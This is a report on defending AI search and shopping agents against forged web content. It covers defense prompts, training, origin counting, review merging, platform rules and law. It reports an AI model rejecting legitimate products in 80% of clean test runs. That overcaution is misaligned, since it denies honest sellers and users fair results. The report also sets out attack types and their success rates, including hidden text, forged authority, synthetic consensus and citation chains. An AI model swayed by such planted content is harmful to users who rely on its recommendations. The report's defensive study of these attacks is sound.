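Ranking a site lower is less drastic than blocking it, and something like this may have happened to Reddit in August 2026. According to Axios, the tracking firm Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations averaged 3.83% from July 18 to August 7 and 0.52% from August 14 to 17. Promptwatch's co-founder Klaas Foppen said the obvious explanation was a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but he couldn't rule out a fault in the firm's data collection.

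The timing doesn't establish why Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* describes two falls. On August 8, the share dropped from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range. On the same day, the proportion of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to one named site jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, links that jump to the rollout of GPT-5.6. But the proportion then stayed level, so the jump doesn't explain the second fall, to below 1% on August 14.

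OpenAI may not have targeted Reddit. Reddit's citations also fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode over the same period, which a decision by OpenAI wouldn't explain. After a similar fall in September 2025, the analyst Kevin Indig pointed to Google's decision to stop letting outside tools fetch 100 results at once. That change probably made it harder for OpenAI's data suppliers to reach the lower-ranked results where Reddit threads often appear.

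ChatGPT also kept using Reddit. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which ChatGPT searched a single Reddit community, going back ten years, and gave it six of the eight citations. In October, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that government health, research and regulator sites had risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites had fallen. That would fit a deliberate shift toward official sources, but rankings alone can't show that anyone intended it.

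Down-weighting on this scale could make forgery unprofitable. If mentions fell as steeply as citations of Reddit did, the illustrative campaign that earned $400 a month would earn about $54, below the $183 needed to break even. But mentions may not fall with citations, because ChatGPT could keep reading threads that it no longer cites. In Ahrefs' data, it already cited fewer than 2% of the Reddit pages it retrieved.

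A single weight for all of Reddit also penalizes a well-run local food forum as much as a community full of advertisers. It gives forgers a reason to move to another site, too. A builder who controls the ranking could set weights by community and type of question, but would have to keep them up to date.

### Instructing the model

Chen and colleagues tested a defense prompt based on security guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks. It required the model to rank evidence in five tiers, check that web addresses were authentic, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as possibly hostile. The table shows the attack success rate with and without the prompt.

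| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, as evidence | 18.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Forged authority | 27.3% → 25.0% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 25.0% → 4.5% |
| Synthetic consensus | 72.7% → 54.5% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
| Citation chain | 65.9% → 68.2% | 61.4% → 45.5% | 45.5% → 25.0% |
| All six conditions | 31.4% → 24.6% | 20.1% → 12.9% | 17.4% → 6.1% |

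The same prompt reduced successful attacks by almost two-thirds on MiniMax-M2.7 but by only about a fifth on Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly half of Gemini's improvement came from resisting false findings in hidden text, and citation chains worked as well as before. One likely reason is that a citation chain supplies the three sources the prompt asks for. The model can follow the rule and still be wrong, because the prompt gives it no way to check whether the sources are independent.

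Schuster and colleagues got a similar result with a shorter instruction. They told their models to assess the credibility of each answer's sources and to ignore simple repetition when choosing. The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preference for the government's answer.

The rest of an agent's setup also affects how often attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models in OpenClaw's standard configuration, which comes with its own instructions, tools and skills. Overall attack success fell from 20.1 to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4 to 13.6% on MiniMax-M2.7, but rose from 31.4 to 34.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. On Gemini, the success rate of forged authority rose from 27.3 to 59.1%. The researchers didn't isolate which part of the setup was responsible, so builders don't know which part to remove.

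The agents also needed an instruction to search. Without it, Gemini searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax in 0.3%. An agent that doesn't search can't read a planted page, so it would score very well on a test that didn't make sure it searched.

### Training the model to ignore copies

Since instructions weren't enough, Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, not to be swayed by repetition. They kept the original model unchanged as the "teacher" and trained a copy, the "student", to match its answers. The teacher received two contradictory tables, once each. The student received the same tables, sometimes with one repeated, and had to give the teacher's answer either way, so it learned to answer as if nothing had been repeated.

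Training minimized this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. In an example with made-up numbers, the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.70. When the social media table appears twice, the untrained student gives the government's answer only 0.35:

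D = 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.35) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.65) = 0.25

Training brings the student's 0.35 closer to 0.70, which reduces D. The loss term with weight 0.2 penalizes changes in the student's answers when nothing is repeated.

The training examples covered 12 fictional entities and used only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers then tested the student on the other 361 entities, with governments and social media users as sources, and added a prompt about credibility. Before training, repeating an unsourced table that contradicted a government's shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points. Training cut this shift by 79.2%, to 9.55 points. When the repeated table came from social media users instead of having no source, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

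The student had evidently learned something more general than a rule about newspapers. But its sensible preference for the government over an unsourced table also weakened, falling from 29.6 to 21.5 points when nothing was repeated.

The main weakness is that the copies were identical. Reworded copies, which misled Gemini 2.5 Pro every time in Metales and colleagues' experiment, might still work. A builder could add such copies to the training data, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test this. The method also requires retraining the model, which most companies that rent one can't do.

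### Counting origins instead of pages

If repetition misleads a model, a builder can remove duplicates before the model reads the evidence. Schuster and colleagues point out that this would have worked in their experiment. On the real web, copies are harder to recognize, and deleting them without regard to who published them could discard useful information, because what matters is how many separate origins a claim has.

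Suppose three pages say that a mattress never sags. Page A, from a sleep institute, reports a test. Page B, a review, cites page A. Page C, a forum post, cites both. A system can count the origins as follows:

1. For each page, record what it relies on for the claim. A relies on its own test, B on A, and C on A and B.
2. Follow these links back to a page that doesn't rely on another. All three lead to A.
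3. Merge origins that have the same owner or author, or that share long passages.
4. Count what remains. Here there is one origin, so the claim gets the weight of one page.

If a magazine had measured the mattress itself, there would be two origins. The number of origins can make a large difference. Suppose the odds that the claim is true are 1 to 9 beforehand, and each independent report multiplies them by 3. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%, while three reports from one origin would raise them only to 3 to 9, or 25%.

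Chen and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, including recording where each claim came from and verifying chains of citations. They argue that instructions to the model can supplement these checks but not replace them. They didn't build or test any of the checks.

Counting origins should work best against citation chains, which had the highest average success rate in the tests. Synthetic consensus is harder to detect this way because the three planted pages deliberately don't cite each other, so they would count as three origins. Shared owners, publication dates or phrases might reveal that the pages are connected, but a careful forger can vary all of these. A stricter system could count a page as a separate origin only if it offers evidence of its own, such as measurements or photos. But that would discount many honest diners who say only that they liked the food, and a forger could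 still invent measurements.

The check also needs more text than many agents read. A 25-word snippet seldom shows where a claim came from, so the system would have to fetch whole pages. It would also have to check sources for every question, while a forger writes three pages only once. Saving the results for frequently retrieved pages would reduce the work.

### Merging repeated claims in reviews

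In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) built and tested a shopping system that counts each claim once. They collected 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. In a sample from four categories, only about 20% of the review text described anything concrete, such as noise or delivery. The rest was mostly general praise and emotion, which makes similar fake reviews harder to spot.

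Sieve, the part of ANTIDOTE that handles reviews, uses a language model to extract claims about specific features, discard general praise and merge claims that mean the same thing. If 40 reviews call an air fryer quiet, the shopping agent sees only that there is positive evidence about noise. If one review calls it loud, the agent also sees that there is negative evidence. It doesn't see how many reviews made either claim.

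To test this, the researchers added invented claims to some reviews of the product that the model had ranked last in each category. The lists averaged about 52 products. The table shows how many places the product rose.

| Share of reviews with invented claims | GPT-5.5, no defense | GPT-5.5, Sieve | Qwen3.5, no defense | Qwen3.5, Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
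| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

When every review is altered, two earlier defenses, SCI-Defense and SafeGEO, still let the product rise 30 to 35 places. Sieve clearly does better against large volumes of false reviews, but it helps much less when only 20% of the reviews are false. It keeps repeated claims from adding up, but still counts the first instance of each false claim. The researchers acknowledge that Sieve doesn't check whether claims are true.

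Empty praise was easier to stop. Adding a sentence of general enthusiasm to every review raised the product only 2 places on either model with Sieve. Without the merging step, the product rose 13 places on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Qwen3.5, which suggests the extraction step lets some praise through as claims. Praise written with knowledge of the defense raised the product 5 and 7 places on the two models.

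On Taobao, Sieve increased the text that GPT-5.5 had to process for each recommendation from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens, and the wait from 20 to 23 seconds. A shop could prepare the merged claims in advance. With Sieve, the share of top-ten products that a language model judged suitable for a simulated shopper rose slightly, from 56.0 to 57.1%.

These tests don't measure one downside of ignoring frequency. If 300 buyers report that a battery failed and one says it works well, the agent sees one negative and one positive entry. A seller could offset hundreds of honest complaints with a single fake review, and a competitor could damage a good product the same way. A builder might keep a rough count of verified buyers for each claim, which would preserve some information about frequency but again reward anyone willing to pay for purchases.

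### Measuring over-caution

A defense can also fail by rejecting honest sources and products. Chen and colleagues measure this with the false rejection rate:

false rejection rate = clean cases in which the answer denies a legitimate product ÷ all clean cases tested

A denial means the answer calls the product fabricated or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the study, but it also rejected legitimate products in eight of the ten clean OpenClaw runs, a rate of 80%. It rejected none in three clean tests with another agent, Hermes, or in eight with ordinary developer tools. The researchers conclude that the problem was probably specific to OpenClaw, though three tests are very few.

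Even a low false rejection rate can outweigh the benefit of a defense if attacks are rare. Suppose planted text reaches the system for 1% of 10,000 questions. A defense that cuts attack success from 30% to 10% prevents 20 bad recommendations. If it also makes the system reject a legitimate product in 2% of the 9,900 clean questions, it causes 198 false rejections. The defense is worthwhile only if a bad recommendation does at least about ten times as much harm as a false rejection. That may well be true of installing software or injecting a peptide, but probably not of choosing a restaurant. If planted text reached 10% of questions instead, the defense would prevent 200 bad recommendations and cause 180 false rejections.

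Chen and colleagues measured false rejection only in their skill tests, so it is unclear whether their defense prompt, which requires two or three independent sources, makes models reject honest new companies that few people have written about. A builder should include such companies in the clean tests, along with questions where the best answer is a product newer than the model's training data.

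### An order for trying them

It makes sense to start with changes that are cheap and easy to reverse, and to leave retraining until last.

| Step | Why at this point | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block or down-weight UGC where official sources answer the question well | It needs only a change of settings and removes little of value | Companies' own rankings, press releases, fake institutions, and every question that still needs forums |
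| 2. Add a defense prompt | It needs no new software | Forged authority and citation chains, at least on some models |
| 3. Merge copies and count origins | It requires whole pages and more computation | Pages in different words that don't cite each other |
| 4. In shops, merge claims from reviews | It can run in advance, but it hides how common a complaint is | A single invented claim |
| 5. Train the model to ignore repetition | It requires control of the model | Reworded copies, which the published method didn't cover |

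After each step, the builder should repeat both the attacks and the clean tests on the complete system. Gemini's results in OpenClaw's standard setup show that a change can protect one model but make another easier to mislead.

None of these steps would reliably stop a single page with no honest competition, such as Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking. The defense prompt might, since it asks for more than one source, but that test could also reject an honest specialist's page on an obscure subject. A less drastic response is to give the answer and state that the claim comes from one page, naming its publisher. An agent could also ask the user to confirm before it installs software or makes a payment based on such evidence. Neither measure makes the claim more reliable, and a user in a hurry may confirm without checking.

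## What platforms, search engines and the law can do

Defenses inside an AI system leave the planted comment online, where people and other systems can still read it. Platforms, search engines and governments can act on the forgery itself. Their measures help, according to the break-even calculation, if they make the forgery more expensive or remove it sooner.

### Proof of personhood

On March 25, 2026, Reddit's chief executive Steve Huffman announced new rules for automated accounts. PPC Land (2026) reports that permitted bots get an "[App]" label and that suspected bots will be easier to report. It also reports that Reddit was already removing an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. Reddit may also ask an account that behaves like software to confirm that a person is behind it. Biometric Update gives posting speed as an example of such behavior and quotes Reddit as saying these checks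 "will be rare".

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without revealing who that person is. Reddit is considering three methods, only some of which meet that definition.

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey (a login key stored on a device) | Someone performed a physical action | One person can do this for many accounts |
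| Biometric service such as World ID | The account belongs to a distinct person | That person may be posting for money |
| Government ID, checked by another company | The person has an official identity | Reddit considers it the least private option and would use it only where the law requires, as in the UK and Australia |

How much account verification adds to a forger's costs depends on how many accounts the attack needs. Suppose Reddit required a biometric check for every account in the illustrative campaigns, and people would lend their identities for $20 each. The campaign with ten established accounts would cost $200 more, and its profit over three months would fall from $877 to $677. The campaign that needs votes from 1,000 new accounts would cost $20,000 more and lose a lot of money. Requiring a passkey instead would add only a little labor to either campaign.

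None of these checks would stop a peptide company from paying a real person to post. Huffman also chose not to restrict AI-written text across the site, so someone can pass the checks and then paste in a chatbot's recommendation.

Much of the privacy risk from ID checks falls on honest users. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Huffman promised no system would reveal a user's identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to the checking company. Even so, several users told Reddit they would leave if it made ID checks compulsory. People who discuss an illness or a hormone treatment under a pseudonym have good reason to worry, and their first-hand accounts are the kind that make forums useful to an AI system.

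Detectors can also flag real people by mistake. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, so if a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, about 121,000 real people would have to prove they are genuine. One Reddit user said she lost an Instagram account this way and could not recover it even after sending videos of herself. Hostile users could also report people whose opinions they dislike, to force them through a check.

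### Removing fake posts and votes

In July 2026 Reddit said it was using language models to find coordinated fake behavior that its older systems had missed. *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says Reddit caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments per day in the first quarter, by the company's own count. Reddit also says it revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day.

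These are Reddit's own figures, and PPC Land (2026) notes that Huffman's post doesn't describe the systems behind them in detail. The comparison period is also unclear. Bloomberg reports that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, while *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) compares the figure with the previous three months. More importantly, the totals don't show how many fake votes Reddit missed or how long the ones it caught counted before it revoked them.

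Revoking forged votes within minutes helps because it gives them little time to lift a comment up the thread. It does little to raise the cost of forgery. At a tenth of a cent per vote, the price assumed in the earlier example, replacing 2 million votes a day would cost all the forgers together $2,000. Revoking votes directly also avoids the problem that the NATO center found on Bluesky, where fake engagement outlasted many of the accounts behind it.

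Platforms may have to remove posts within hours. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup places content on Reddit for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the startup's posts within a day. Reddit has since removed some of those posts, and Ahmed has responded by continuing to publish new ones. Suspending the accounts would be a stronger deterrent, as the break-even example showed.

Reddit also announced in October 2026 that it plans to end anonymous browsing, partly to curb unauthorized scraping (Slashdot, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In*, 2026). This may reduce how much Reddit text reaches AI tools that have no agreement with the company, but OpenAI and Google have content deals with it. The change wouldn't make fake comments harder to post, and it could hinder independent studies of Reddit.

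### The burden on moderators

Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. They can't see Reddit's login and device data, so they have to judge a suspicious thread mostly by its content. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, warned that existing ways of governing online communities might not work against AI-generated text.

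Fake comments take much more work to check than to produce. In the earlier example, a language model wrote 100 comments for 15 cents. A moderator who spends two minutes on each needs more than three hours to check them, and also has to check the honest comments around them.

Some platform features add to this work. In January 2025 moderators reported that bot farms were using a new option to hide an account's posting history. One suggested limiting the option to accounts at least a year old, with the slogan "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms." New users would lose some privacy under that rule, and a forger could still get around it by buying an older account.

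Moderators are also not always independent. Ahmed said that some customers in niche industries had run their own topic communities, which had helped them get cited by AI tools. Whoever runs a community decides what to remove from it, so an AI system that treats all of Reddit as moderated would treat a community controlled by a seller as equally trustworthy.

### Reputation that starts from trusted parties

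A platform or search engine can also change how it adds up votes and links so that extra accounts add little influence. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman worked out when this is possible.

Cheng and Friedman describe a community as a network of members, with arrows showing who trusts whom and how much. A reputation rule uses this network to give each member a score. The rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on who the members are. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial rules that rank nobody above anybody else.

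The proof uses an extreme attack in which the attacker creates one fake member for every real one and copies all the arrows between the real members, so that the network consists of two identical halves. A symmetric rule must score both halves identically, so the attacker's copy of the most trusted member gets the same score as the original.

A rule can avoid this by starting from particular members whom someone has decided to trust. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in 2004, does this for websites. People check a small set of sites by hand, and only those sites receive starting trust. It then spreads through links, much as in PageRank:

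trust(A) = 0.15 × start(A) + 0.85 × (trust(T₁) ÷ C(T₁) + … + trust(Tₙ) ÷ C(Tₙ))

As before, T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The two restaurants from the earlier link-farm example show the difference:

1. A reviewer checks a newspaper's page and gives it a starting value of 100. All other pages start at 0. With no incoming links, the newspaper's page scores 0.15 × 100 = 15.
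2. The newspaper's page has two links, one of them to the good restaurant, which scores 0.85 × 15 ÷ 2 = 6.4.
3. The bad restaurant has links from ten farm pages. No trusted page links to any of them, so the restaurant scores 0, and would still score 0 with a thousand farm pages.
4. The bad restaurant's owner then gets a link added to the newspaper's page. Its three links now pass on 4.25 each, and both restaurants score 4.25.
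5. The owner links the bad restaurant's page to all ten farm pages, which link only back to it. If x is the restaurant's score, x = 4.25 + 0.85 × 0.85 × x, so x = 15.3.

Under TrustRank, the link farm couldn't create trust, but it could multiply the trust it received from outside by 3.6. An attacker therefore needs a link from a trusted page, which is harder to get than a new page, but the farm still increases the value of that link.

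Cheng and Friedman showed that fake identities can't improve an attacker's rank under a stricter rule, in which a member's score depends only on the single strongest path from a trusted party. In the example, the bad restaurant would stay at 4.25 whatever fake identities its owner created. But ten honest, independent recommendations would also count no more than the strongest one.

This protection puts newcomers and outsiders at a disadvantage. An excellent new restaurant that no trusted page has linked to scores 0, the same as a link farm. Giving every newcomer a little weight would let attackers gain influence by creating many accounts. If a new account's vote counts for a hundredth of a veteran's, 1,000 new accounts have as much weight as ten veterans. Scores also depend on the choice of starting sites. If they are all large English-language publications, a respected forum in another language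 may score poorly because few of them link to it.

Aged accounts also get around the protection, unless the platform notices the sale and resets their trust.

### Google's policy on AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of search spam. The earlier definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into "ranking content highly". Schwartz compares the two wordings in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Gizmodo reported the change the same day in *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

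The penalties are the same as for other spam. Google uses software and human reviewers to find offending sites, and may rank them lower or leave them out of its results. If a site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may also remove more of its pages from Search or exclude it from features such as Top Stories.

The definition doesn't explain what counts as manipulating an AI answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026) points out that nobody outside Google knows how it distinguishes earning a mention from engineering one. The policy's examples don't make this clear, and many were written for an older kind of spam. For instance, the policy forbids sending someone a product in exchange for a write-up that includes a link, but an AI tool can pick up a brand's name without one. Google does reserve the right to act against practices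 it hasn't listed.

Another Google rule covers content that outsiders place on a well-known site mainly to benefit from its ranking. It exempts press release services and forums, two of the channels that companies have used to reach AI answers. In the European Economic Area, Google no longer penalizes such pages but may rank them separately from the rest of the site. Separate ranking may be enough to stop them from benefiting from the site's reputation, but Google says that this doesn't happen immediately.

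The penalties also work poorly against planted comments. Google can demote a shoe company that publishes a misleading list on its own site. But when the company plants a comment on Reddit, the page belongs to Reddit, and demoting the thread also hides the honest comments. Demoting the company instead would let a competitor harm it by planting comments in its name, the same problem site owners feared with the Penguin update.

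Google has issued several spam updates since the change. Search Engine Journal said the June update enforced the new wording along with the rest of the policy, though Google hadn't said how it would detect manipulated AI answers. In *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, Montti (2026) cites reports that the August update focused on mass-produced AI text. Neither source shows how often Google has penalized anyone for manipulating an AI answer.

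Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, reported that in October Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to "tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content, or web apps". Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, reads this as a sign of more penalties to come. The change puts more of the policing on companies that host other people's pages.

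The best evidence that the answers themselves have changed comes from SEO specialist Lily Ray, who examined 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited a company's own "best of" list that ranked the company first, they left that company out of the recommendation 83% of the time (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*).

In those cases the forger got a citation without an endorsement, which suggests that Google's system discounts self-praise. But the 83% figure has no baseline. If Google would otherwise have recommended these companies in 5% of answers, a 17% rate would still be a gain. Ray also advises companies that Google has penalized, and so has a commercial interest in dramatic findings.

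### Consumer law in the United States and Britain

Governments can fine even companies that have little to lose if Google demotes or removes their sites. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product. It also forbids selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes and views from bots, if the buyer uses them to misrepresent their own importance for a commercial purpose.

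A comment in which a mattress company poses as a satisfied customer would probably count as a fake testimonial, even on a general forum. Fake upvotes are a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether making the comment look popular misrepresents the influence of the company that bought them. The rule also defines these indicators as metrics that the public uses to judge influence, a definition that fits a download count less well if only software agents read it.

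A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate. The illustrative campaign made $877 in three months, so a 1.7% chance of a single maximum penalty would cancel its expected profit. Whether the rule deters such campaigns depends on whether the actual chance is close to that. In December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies. A warning does the recipient little harm, and a seller with a disposable brand in another country may never receive one.

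British law applies to more of the parties involved in fake reviews. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose ban on fake reviews began in April 2025, makes it illegal to write or commission a fake review or to offer services that help others do so. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

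The act also covers information derived from reviews, such as ratings. A product summary by an AI shopping agent could plausibly count as such information, and the company running the agent would then have its own duty to screen for fake reviews. The extent of that duty would depend on what a regulator or court considers reasonable.

The authority began by helping businesses comply and said it would not enforce the fake-review rules for the first three months. In 2025 it secured promises from Google and Amazon to act faster against fake reviews and the businesses that benefit from them, but those promises followed investigations under earlier law.

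### Banning SIM farms

Governments can ban SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that forgers use to receive verification codes. The University of Cambridge describes Britain as the first country in Europe to legislate against them, in April 2025, but that is when the government announced the ban, which was part of the Crime and Policing Bill. The law had not yet taken effect when Cambridge published its findings in December 2025.

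After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering codes for Russian numbers in September 2025, but some kept operating from Russia with numbers from other countries. A national ban can therefore raise the price of that country's numbers without closing the market.

Raising the price of one country's phone numbers has more effect on some platforms than on others. WhatsApp and Telegram reveal a number's country, so someone targeting British users there needs British numbers. On a site that doesn't show the number, a forger who wants to influence an AI answer can use numbers from the cheapest country. Even where forgers have to pay more, the increase matters mainly to campaigns that need many accounts.

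### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that an overview had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The court ordered Google not to repeat such claims about two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

According to the published headnotes of its judgment, LG München I (2026) treated AI Overviews as Google's own content rather than as search results, so Google can't rely on the Digital Services Act, the EU law that limits a host's liability for what others post. PPC Land (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the overviews use their own words, that they contained claims found in no source, and that treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy.

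This reasoning doesn't fit planted text exactly. If a company plants a lie about a rival and the overview repeats it, the claim does appear in a source, and the rival may be able to sue whoever wrote it. That weakens every argument except the one that Google put the claim in its own words. The headnotes also concern unlawful statements about companies, so they don't obviously help a diner misled by praise for a bad restaurant.

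The ruling is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). If other courts follow it, AI companies would have a direct financial reason to check negative claims but less reason to check recommendations, which are what most commercial forgers want.

### Who should bear the cost

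The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves. Google told The Decoder (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, which implies that at least part of the fault lies with whoever put it there.

The case for making AI companies pay for false claims is that they choose the sources, repeat the claims and profit from the answers. They can also limit the damage from a comment that nobody has removed. But a company that has to pay for every false claim may drop small or unfamiliar sources. Honest newcomers would then lose visibility, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected legitimate products in the OpenClaw tests.

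Platforms can see which accounts share devices and vote together, so they can detect many forgeries more easily than an AI company can. They also profit from users' posts, which Reddit, for example, licenses to AI companies. The objection to relying on platforms is that they would pass much of the work to volunteers, who receive none of that money. Platforms also can't tell from a thread alone how many AI answers use it.

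Advertisers cause the harm, so it is fair to hold them responsible first. They also know whether they paid for a comment, while everyone else has to infer it. But they are hard to catch. If only one campaign in a thousand leads to a $53,088 penalty, the expected penalty per campaign is $53, far less than the $877 profit.

Legal scholars often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. No single party fits that description here, because each holds only part of the information needed. An AI company could give platforms a confidential list of the threads its system retrieves most often on commercial topics, and the platforms could check the accounts in those threads first. A leak would do serious damage, because forgers could use the list to choose which threads to target.

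Reddit could pay reviewers to do the checking instead of relying on volunteers. One percent of its $60 million deal with Google would pay for 20,000 hours at $30 an hour. Paid reviewers could examine account data that moderators never see, though they would know less than regular users about which restaurant recommendations sound wrong.
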